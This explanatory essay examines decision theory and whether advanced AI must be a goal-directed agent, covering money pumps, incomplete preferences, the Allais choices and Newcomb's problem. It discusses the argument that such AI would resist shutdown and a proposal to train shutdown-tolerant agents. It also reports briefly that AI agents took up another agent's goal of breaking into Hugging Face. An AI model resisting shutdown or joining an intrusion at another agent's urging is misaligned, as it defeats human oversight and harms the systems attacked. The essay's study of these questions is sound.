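# Is there an ideal decision theory, and must advanced AI be an agent?

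## The two questions and how they are connected

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Philosophers and economists use it mostly to think about people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use it, both to design machines and to predict how very capable machines will behave.

The forecasting use raises two questions. The philosophical question is whether a single decision theory is correct for every chooser and every problem. The technological question is whether advanced AI must be an agent, meaning a system that selects its actions for their expected effect on some goal. A familiar argument in AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI, connects them. If there is one right way to choose, and departing from it leads to worse results, then systems good enough to avoid those results will end up choosing that way, and a system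 that chooses that way looks a lot like an agent with goals. People who make this argument worry that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

### What a decision theory is

A decision theory is a rule for picking an option, given the chooser's beliefs about the world and preferences over outcomes. The orthodox rule is expected utility theory. It starts from a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

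EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o that option A might have. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose someone going for a walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 6 whatever the weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and −5 if it rains. The forecast chance of rain is 30%.

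| | Dry (70%) | Rain (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | −5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 |

So the walker should carry the umbrella, but only by a small margin. Leaving it scores 10 − 15p, where p is the chance of rain, and this equals the score of 6 for carrying it when p = 4/15, or about 27%. If the forecast were 25%, the walker should leave it at home.

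The numbers measure preference, not money, and most decision theorists no longer read them as amounts of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to find them, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The walker is offered a lottery between the best outcome (dry, hands free) and the worst (soaked), and the odds are adjusted until the lottery seems exactly as good as carrying the umbrella. For this walker, that happens at an 11/15 chance of the best outcome, because the umbrella's 6 is 11/15 of the way from −5 to 10.

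The sizes of the gaps between the values matter as well as their order. If a soaking is worth 0 instead of −5, the walker still ranks the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now scores 7 and becomes the better choice. Doubling every number and adding ten changes no choice. The theory requires preferences to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't restrict what people want, so their preferences need not be selfish or sensible.

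The words "given A" in the formula can be interpreted in more than one way. This makes no difference in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. But when someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction, the leading theories (causal, evidential and functional decision theory) differ on what the words mean and can recommend different actions.

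Philosophers mainly treat expected utility theory as an account of how people should choose, while classical economists often use it to describe or predict how people do choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The argument about AI needs both uses, since it begins with a claim about how one should choose and ends with a forecast.

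### Three meanings of "ideal"

People who ask for the ideal decision theory may want the true standard of rational choice, which determines whether a choice is rational even if nobody consults it. Or they may want the best procedure to follow or to build into a machine. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a chess analogy to separate the two in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly and would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

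The standard and the procedure can even conflict. If we judge actions by their consequences, we must judge the action of writing a program the same way, and the best program may be one that never applies that standard. The best procedure also depends on the world it runs in. MacAskill points out that in a world where people burned followers of some theory at the stake, nobody should want their child to follow it, however good the theory. On this view, the answer to what we should code into an AI is far messier than any textbook theory, because it depends on the machine's computing power and on particular facts about its surroundings.

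Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory and are the targets of the critique, reject this separation. They judge a decision theory mainly by how much its followers gain. They argue that it would be strange if the correct account of rationality were one that parents hoped their children would never learn.

Engineers have to choose a decision theory whether or not an ideal one exists. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, splits the engineering problem into which decision theory we want an AI to follow and how to implement it. The reasons for choosing a theory can be practical. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical theory of learning systems that share a world with other learners, adopts a form of evidential decision theory because it allows cooperation in ways that causal decision theory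 does not, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal intervention. Neither reason is an argument that evidential decision theory is the true standard.

"Ideal" can also mean the limit that learning systems approach as they improve. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from the problem that the usual standard assumes a chooser who can work out every logical and mathematical truth. For example, a chooser might be offered either 0.6 for certain or a payment equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the only guidance is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly. No realistic machine can do that, and the sensible choice seems to be the 0.6.

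Their alternative sets two requirements for a system that faces a long series of choices. First, the system must not overestimate its earnings on average in the long run. Second, if a rule of thumb keeps predicting higher earnings than the system expects, the system must keep testing that rule, and may go on rejecting it only if the predictions turn out to be false. If no feasible calculation predicts remote digits of π better than chance, a system that meets both requirements comes to value such a digit at one half, and so takes the 0.6.

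The same approach can handle a problem in which no deterministic system can satisfy the standard theory. The first option gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 1 if the system's own program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. A system that knew everything, including its own choice, would always want the option it wasn't going to choose. The learner settles on the first option.

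This kind of ideal is less demanding than it may seem. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that their learner has to bet sensibly on digits of π only eventually, not from the start. They also say that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, which is roughly what a universal best procedure would have to do.

### Three meanings of "agent"

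Technology companies use "agent" to mean a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, contrasts the first chatbots, which answered a prompt and stopped, with later systems, which browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. A model can be an agent in this sense without having any goals of its own. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that for now people supply most of the goals, as when a passenger names a destination and a driverless car works out how to get there.

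In decision theory an agent is whatever does the choosing, usually a person. AI safety research tends to use a stricter definition, on which an agent maximises expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney takes this to mean that, for some utility function, the agent responds to any sequence of choices by following a plan with at least as much expected utility as any other plan open to it. Tarsney describes this as the standard assumption about instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends) in the machine learning and AI safety literatures.

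The definition specifies a pattern of choices but not the mechanism that produces them, so related descriptions can fit some unlikely systems. Naudé reports a study by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy that modelled image-classifying neural networks as utility maximisers for which learning takes effort. The model predicted the classification performance of 200 networks with more than 94% accuracy, yet hardly anyone would call an image classifier an agent. Chai and Railton give the usual reason, that these systems take no actions beyond predicting and categorising, and they also apply it to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

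Another sense of "agent" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he called the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and an agent in this sense is a system whose behaviour can be predicted well this way. Levine grants that with calculators and compilers, only the human operator has a goal. But Levine thinks the stance is increasingly useful with AI agents; when one of them books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is a harder case for anyone who thinks all the goals are ours. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of breaking in, and that goal came from another AI agent.

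Agency in this last sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton propose seven capacities instead of a single definition: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside control. A system can have much of one and little of another. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty has these capacities only to a low degree, but they see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. If that is right, the question about advanced AI is partly how much agency it will have, and of which kinds.

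A coding assistant is an agent in the product sense, but its choices across thousands of tasks may not fit one utility function, and ascribing a lasting goal to it may not help predict what it does next week.

### The inference in four steps

With the vocabulary in place, the argument that joins the two questions runs as follows.

1. Rational choice has one form: there is a single correct decision theory, and it involves maximising expected utility.
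2. Departures from that form are costly: a chooser who departs from it will, in some situations, end up worse off by its own lights.
3. Capable AI will shed those costs: training, competition or the system's own efforts will remove the departures.
4. So advanced AI will be a goal-directed agent.

The closest published version is in Thornley's *there are no coherence theorems*, which sets out the argument in order to attack it. The argument starts from supposed theorems on which any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that some other available strategy beats. Its next premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not do that, and its conclusion is that they will be representable as maximising expected utility. Thornley notes that writers typically add that such agents will seem goal-directed, seek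 power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

The words "ideal" and "agent" both change meaning during the argument. In step 1, "ideal" refers to the true standard of choice, while in step 3 it refers to where improving systems end up. Steps 1 to 3 show at most that a system will be an agent in the decision-theoretic sense, but step 4 requires an agent whose behaviour we could predict from its goals. The argument may still hold, but each of these shifts needs to be justified.

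Step 1 is a claim about how one should choose, so theorems and thought experiments bear on it. The theorems derive expected utility from axioms, which are conditions on preferences that are supposed to seem reasonable on their own. The thought experiments compare a theory's advice with people's judgement about a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory but lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Behavioural data show that people's choices violate the theory in many real situations, but not how people ought to choose. Data on the choices of language models have the same limitation.

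**Evidence on step 2.** The best-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that is certain to leave the chooser worse off. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. They will swap A for B, swap B for C, and hand over C plus a dollar to get A back. The loss follows logically from the preferences if the trades are offered, but whether anyone will offer them, and how much a chooser who rarely meets them loses, are empirical questions.

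Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out in a forum post that such proofs apply when nobody could model the chooser's behaviour as expected utility maximisation. The proofs don't show what procedure the chooser has to use to decide.

Step 3 is a forecast about what training and competition do to machines, so the relevant evidence is empirical, above all experiments on whether models' choices become more consistent as the models become more capable. The step also has weaker versions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) denies that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms, but finds some pressure in that direction for systems that are already a little goal-directed. Naudé suggests that AI systems may come closer than humans to the perfectly rational chooser of economics, but notes that finite computing power keeps them from reaching it.

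**Evidence on step 4.** This step is partly conceptual, since it depends on whether a system whose choices fit some utility function thereby has goals in any sense worth worrying about. Proposed AI designs could provide counterexamples. Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the safest form of AI would be strictly non-agentic. If such a system were built and had very advanced abilities, it would show that capability does not require agency. Experiments can test how far existing models pursue goals, and observing deployed systems can show what they do outside the laboratory.

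We should be careful about what we infer from observing AI agents, because advanced AI could turn out to be goal-directed for reasons unrelated to steps 1 to 3. Bengio and colleagues argue that commercial and military competition is already selecting for more agentic systems. Chai and Railton offer another reason, which is that acting in the world is itself a way to learn. For example, AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, got better as its developers removed human input. If AI agents became widespread, that would fit either explanation equally well, and we still wouldn't know whether an AI deliberately built without goals would have to acquire them.

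## What the axioms of expected utility prove

The claim that departures from expected utility are costly usually starts from a theorem of the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, meaning options that give each possible outcome some probability. They proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are:

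- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries. They prefer one of them or are indifferent, and never find the two impossible to rank.
- Transitivity: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, if the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
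- Continuity: if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

The umbrella example shows how the axioms produce the numbers. Continuity ensures that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as carrying the umbrella. For this walker, that gamble has an 11/15 chance of the best outcome, or about 73%. Independence lets us substitute that gamble for the umbrella inside any larger gamble without changing what the walker prefers. We can therefore reduce every option to a single chance of the best outcome, and completeness and transitivity put the options in one consistent order. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 70% chance of the best outcome, so the walker prefers to carry it, which matches our earlier expected utility calculation.

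The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It doesn't give anyone a reason to have such preferences, and someone who violates an axiom has made no mathematical mistake. The theorem also has nothing to do with losing money. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviews the other results that writers on AI cite and finds that none of them shows that people who violate the axioms are liable to lose money. Savage's theorem derives the chooser's probabilities as well as their utilities from axioms, but it doesn't involve losses either. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain only a person's degrees of belief, not their preferences.

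The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that breaking an axiom leaves an agent worse off. Under the theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that are all above zero. But the proof assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be an argument for having them, and we need a different kind of argument for that.

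### Money pumps and foresight

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something they prefer. They start with A. They pay $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They now have A again, are $3 poorer, and would make the same trades again.

People can easily end up with preferences like these. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Each step up in rank seems worth $500 of salary, so the academic prefers A to B and B to C. But moving from assistant to full professor doesn't seem worth $1,000, so they also prefer C to A.

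Gustafsson defends all four axioms but considers this version of the argument weak. The academic loses only by considering each offer without looking ahead. If an exploiter knows things that the victim doesn't, the loss need not be a sign of irrationality, so a fair test has to reveal the whole series of offers in advance. The academic can then use backward induction, working out what they would do at the end and reasoning back to the start. At the third offer, holding B, they would pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A and $3 poorer, while refusing it means keeping C and being only $1 poorer, so they would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between keeping A and paying $1 for C, and they pay the dollar because they prefer C.

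To exploit a chooser with foresight, Gustafsson puts the fee first. The chooser holds A, and the exploiter offers to go away for $1. If the chooser refuses, the exploiter will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if they refuse that too, to swap A for C. The chooser would accept the third offer, so at the second they would be deciding between B and C, and would take B. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore means ending up with B. They prefer A to B, even at the cost of a dollar, so they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. By adding more rounds, Gustafsson gets the fee above $1 million.

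A common objection is that this kind of reasoning proves too much, because an infinite series of offers can trap people whose preferences are sensible. Suppose each offer adds more money, so each step looks like an improvement, but anyone who accepts every offer has to return all the money and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that a chooser with foresight can't be required to accept every offer, because if they expected to accept all the later ones, they would refuse the first.

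The upfront version needs assumptions besides the cycle. The chooser's preferences must be strong enough that a small fee wouldn't reverse them, and each choice must depend only on the options still open. Gustafsson also assumes that if preferences would force a person into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational in every situation. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. That may be fine for a theory of rationality, but a forecast about machines depends on the likely effects.

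### Sticking to a plan

The chooser could also escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson finds six versions of it in the literature and rejects them all.

The difficulty comes at the last offer, where the resolute chooser has to keep A although they prefer C. If they still prefer C then, all things considered, Gustafsson thinks keeping A is irrational. If making the plan changed their preferences, they escaped by giving up their cyclic preferences, which they should do according to the argument. And if the plan makes it impossible for them to accept C, then they had the extra option of binding themselves at the start, and the exploiter can still exploit them by making that option expensive.

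A more tempting version supposes that the chooser cares about keeping to plans or not being exploited. Taking C after breaking a plan is then a different outcome from simply having C, and the cycle may disappear. Gustafsson answers that the chooser's reasons for the plan no longer apply by the last offer, and that caring about the plan for its own sake is like caring about a sunk cost. He also points out that if we may redescribe outcomes as finely as we like, no sequence of choices could count as irrational.

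These arguments are about what it is rational to do, and they are much weaker as predictions. A machine might refuse the last offer because its training made it keep to plans. Gustafsson could rightly say that such a machine faces a different problem from the one he set, but it would still keep its money despite having cyclic preferences.

### Options that resist ranking

A chooser who has to pick will always pick something, but they can still violate completeness, because there are two ways to lack a preference. The first is indifference, as when someone faces two pots of $10 and will take whichever gets an extra dollar. The second is what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, even after a dollar is added to the egg. A chooser with such a gap violates completeness,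 and no utility function can represent their preferences.

A lot depends on this axiom, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three assume that the chooser's preferences are complete.

The simplest money pump against gaps has two swaps. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away. The chooser can't rank B against A or A-minus, so they may swap A for B and then B for A-minus. They end up with the egg and one dollar less, although they knew from the start what the offers would be.

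But they don't have to do this, because their preferences also allow them to keep B at the second swap. Under a rule Thornley proposes, the chooser never picks an option that is worse than one they have already turned down, which makes the loss impossible. After giving up A, they keep B because A-minus is worse than A.

Thornley also proves that the rule never makes people act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they reason backwards from the end. To make someone act against a preference, the rule would have to forbid the better of two options because it is worse than something they had turned down, leaving them with the other. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than what they had turned down. Someone who reasoned backwards would have foreseen this and avoided reaching that choice.

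Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which is meant to force the loss. The chooser holds A, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, each one only if the chooser refuses the offer before it:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B minus $1.

At the fourth offer the chooser might take either option, because they can't rank A against B minus $1. Taking B at the third offer is therefore safer, since going on can lead to something worse than B and to nothing better. The second offer is then a choice between A minus $2 and B, which they also can't rank, so they might pay the $2. They therefore pay $1 at the beginning for an egg that was already theirs, because doing so avoids that risk and gives up nothing they prefer.

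Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 will not go on to pay $2, so it has no risk to insure against. Gustafsson objects to the rule itself. He thinks that once the better option is gone, an agent can rationally take any remaining option that isn't worse than the others. Thornley doesn't need to settle that, because the question about AI is whether advanced systems will follow some such rule, and they have good reason to if it makes them no worse off by their own preferences.

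Other philosophers had already questioned whether rationality requires completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they avoid cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, builds on this kind of work with a rule for choosing among whole plans. He sets a higher standard than avoiding forced losses, requiring that the chooser never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

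Sure gains are what Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, think incomplete preferences leave on the table. Their example is two friends, John and David, who own a pizza together and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

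As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they may be left with mushroom when they could have swapped it for anchovy and then swapped the anchovy for pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract that John and David sign before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto with some probability, and David gives up his with some other probability. The contract sets the two probabilities so that the pair get anchovy exactly as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If that happens 10% of the time, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. The contract removes the gaps in their joint preferences that had blocked this improvement. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete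 preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that only a utility maximiser has no such incentive.

They don't present this as a finished proof. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but, oddly, take each later offer without considering the next. If they disagree about which offers will come up, there may be no contract that suits both. Preference gaps also may not all come from an internal committee. Someone who can't rank an egg against an album doesn't necessarily contain two parties with vetoes who could strike a bargain.

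A commenter on Petersen's post argued that Petersen's rule closes all the gaps in the chooser's preferences at the first step rather than preserving them. The worry is that a chooser who must commit to an acceptable plan at the outset, and avoid every sure loss after that, may from then on behave just like someone with complete preferences.

The dispute matters in practice because *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they stay useful but are willing to let people shut them down. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent would have a reason to undo that training, and they say their argument counts against such proposals. I think neither side has shown what a trained system would do, since both reason about idealised choosers who know every offer in advance.

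Gaps in preferences cause trouble even without a series of trades. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two plausible principles. The first is that you must prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. The second is that you needn't think one gamble worse than another if it is certain not to leave you with an outcome you like less. Suppose a coin toss decides both of two gambles. The first pays the egg plus $1 on heads and the album plus $1 on tails. The second pays the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first gamble offers the same prizes at the same odds with a dollar added, so the first principle requires you to prefer it. But however the coin lands, you will be comparing an egg with an album and won't be able to say that the second gamble left you worse off, so the second principle allows you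 not to think it worse. A theory that allows gaps has to give up one of the two principles.

### The Allais choices and attitudes to risk

The economist Maurice Allais posed the best-known challenge to independence. His example uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. People choose first between options 1 and 2, then between options 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
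| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people pick option 1, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They then pick option 4, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Each choice seems reasonable, but together they violate independence. Options 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do options 3 and 4, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, option 1 pays the same as option 3, and option 2 pays the same as option 4. Someone who picks option 1 should therefore pick option 3.

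No utility function can reproduce the popular pattern. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1, and winning $5 million has a utility of 2. Option 1 then scores 1 and option 2 scores 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09. Option 3 scores 0.11 and option 4 scores 0.20. The riskier option scores 0.09 higher in both pairs. Different utilities could change the size or direction of this gap, but the gap would always be the same in both pairs.

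The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the popular pattern can be rational, and in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she offers a theory that allows it. On her view, people may reasonably differ in how much they care about a gamble's worst outcomes, even if they agree about how good each outcome is. For a gamble that gives a better outcome y with probability p and a worse outcome x otherwise, her formula is:

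Value = U(x) + r(p) × [U(y) − U(x)]

The chooser is sure of getting at least x. The second term adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r that represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. A cautious chooser might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only one quarter.

With that function and the same utilities, option 3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and option 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the cautious chooser takes option 4. Option 2 has three outcomes, so we add the improvements one at a time. The 99% chance of getting at least $1 million adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and the 10% chance of going from there to $5 million adds 0.10² × 1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.9901. Option 1 is worth 1, so the chooser takes it over option 2, and the two choices together match the popular pattern.

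Gustafsson's reply is another money pump. With these numbers, the cautious chooser starts with $1 million for certain. An exploiter will draw a ticket and, if it is one of the first eleven, offer to swap the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The chooser would then accept, because that chance is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. But before the draw, going along with this amounts to holding option 2, which they like less than the million. So they will pay the exploiter a dollar to call it off. They could have kept both the million and the dollar by declining to pay and then declining the swap.

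Is it irrational to pay to avoid an offer that you know you would accept, as people do with temptations? Gustafsson would say that their preferences are at fault, whereas a defender of Buchak could say that a resolute chooser refuses both to pay and to accept the offer, and so loses nothing. I don't think the money pump gives someone who already finds the Allais pattern reasonable much reason to reject it, because the argument assumes that plans don't constrain later choices.

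Even Gustafsson has no true money pump for continuity. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. They would pay, say, a cent to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. Gustafsson finds this close to exploitation, but the person gets a lower risk of death for each cent, so the loss isn't certain.

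### Whether exploitation would make a machine comply

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the idea that developers' efforts to make AI competent will also stop it from being exploitable, and so bring it into line with the axioms. He does so partly because of the gap over continuity. A machine that saw infinite suffering as infinitely bad might accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, and it isn't obvious that competition or training would remove that trait.

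His main objection is that the effort spent on making a machine's preferences consistent might be better spent on, say, teaching it finance. A money pump hurts a machine only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods it would trade for. People who exploit others rarely use money pumps. They lie, make threats, or use their better knowledge of the stock market. A machine with consistent preferences would still be vulnerable to all of these methods.

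Consistency also takes computing power. If a machine distinguishes enough possible states of the world, deciding by expected utility becomes intractable, and the machine must either distinguish fewer states or approximate the calculation.

Bales adds a subtler problem for a machine designing its own successor. Suppose the machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor's preferences transitive by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original machine prefers C.

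Company boards suggest that decision-makers with somewhat inconsistent preferences can survive competition. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has cyclic preferences although none of its members does. Many boards vote by majority anyway, in markets where bad decisions lose money. Bales admits that this evidence is loose, and a board differs from a single trained system in many ways. But the example counts against the idea that strong competition always eliminates cyclic preferences.

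He still expects exploitation to push advanced AI somewhat closer to expected utility, especially in situations that come up often. According to AI Impacts, a system would correct its own inconsistent preferences only if it detected the inconsistency, faced a large enough chance of loss to make correction a priority, saw the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its preferences. Its makers could correct them instead, but they would more likely aim to give it the preferences they want than to make it consistent.

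### Theorems and their premises

The title of Thornley's post annoyed some readers. One objected in the comments that the same reasoning would show that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since nobody has proved that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem always hold. Thornley answered that writers on AI already used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. No cited theorem establishes this. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up by another writer, makes the claim more precise, proves that it is false in general, and discusses variations on it.

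The comparison with voting is still a good one. Arrow's theorem is useful because it shows designers of voting systems which attractive properties they can't combine. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is useful in much the same way, because it shows that a machine's preferences can't satisfy all four axioms unless some utility function represents them. We can find out whether a particular machine satisfies the axioms only by studying its choices.

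## Cases where the leading decision theories disagree

The axioms rule out some combinations of preferences, but they don't determine how to interpret "given A" in the expected utility formula. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory can recommend different actions when a choice is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. Someone faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and gone away. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected them to take both.

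| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the option that would be the best news. Taking one box would be strong evidence that the box is full, and taking both would be strong evidence that it is empty:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
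- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the choice causes, and the choice can't change what is already in the box. If p is the chance that the box is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

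The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If her accuracy is q, then under EDT taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000. These are equal when q = 0.5005, so EDT favors taking one box when her accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

### What each theory holds fixed

To evaluate an option, a chooser imagines taking it and works out what else would be different. Under EDT, they hold fixed only what they have observed and adjust every other belief according to its correlation with the act. Under CDT, they hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the opaque box.

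Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a different rule in *Functional Decision Theory* (FDT). The chooser imagines their decision procedure giving a different output, and imagines everything that depends on that output changing too. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still showed 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares think an accurate predictor is related to the chooser in the same way, because she has a model of how the chooser decides. When followers of FDT imagine taking both boxes, they also imagine that she predicted it. They therefore expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, as under EDT, and take one box.

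A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins works similarly. The twins are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, since that pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates because doing so is evidence that the other twin will cooperate too. A follower of FDT also cooperates, because both twins are running the same procedure.

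*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that FDT differs from CDT in two separate ways. The paper draws each problem as a causal diagram with one point for the act and another for the decision rule, which specifies an act for every possible observation. The theories differ in which point the chooser works with and in what the chooser does to it. In the table, U is utility, D the act, R the rule and O what the chooser has observed. "Do" means setting something by hand, which cuts it off from its causes.

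| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Expected U given D and O (this is EDT) | Expected U given do(D) and O (this is CDT) | As for causal, but with logical links added |
| Updateless | Expected U given R | Expected U given do(R) | As for causal, but with logical links added (this is FDT) |

The logical links are those between the calculators or between the twins. The rows separate updateful choosers, who pick the best act in light of what they have observed, from updateless choosers, who follow the rule that looked best before they observed anything.

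### Smoking and termites

The usual objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the chooser and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and other people 1% of the time. If smokers all have the lesion and nobody else does, EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends not smoking. That seems silly, because not smoking can't remove the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking.

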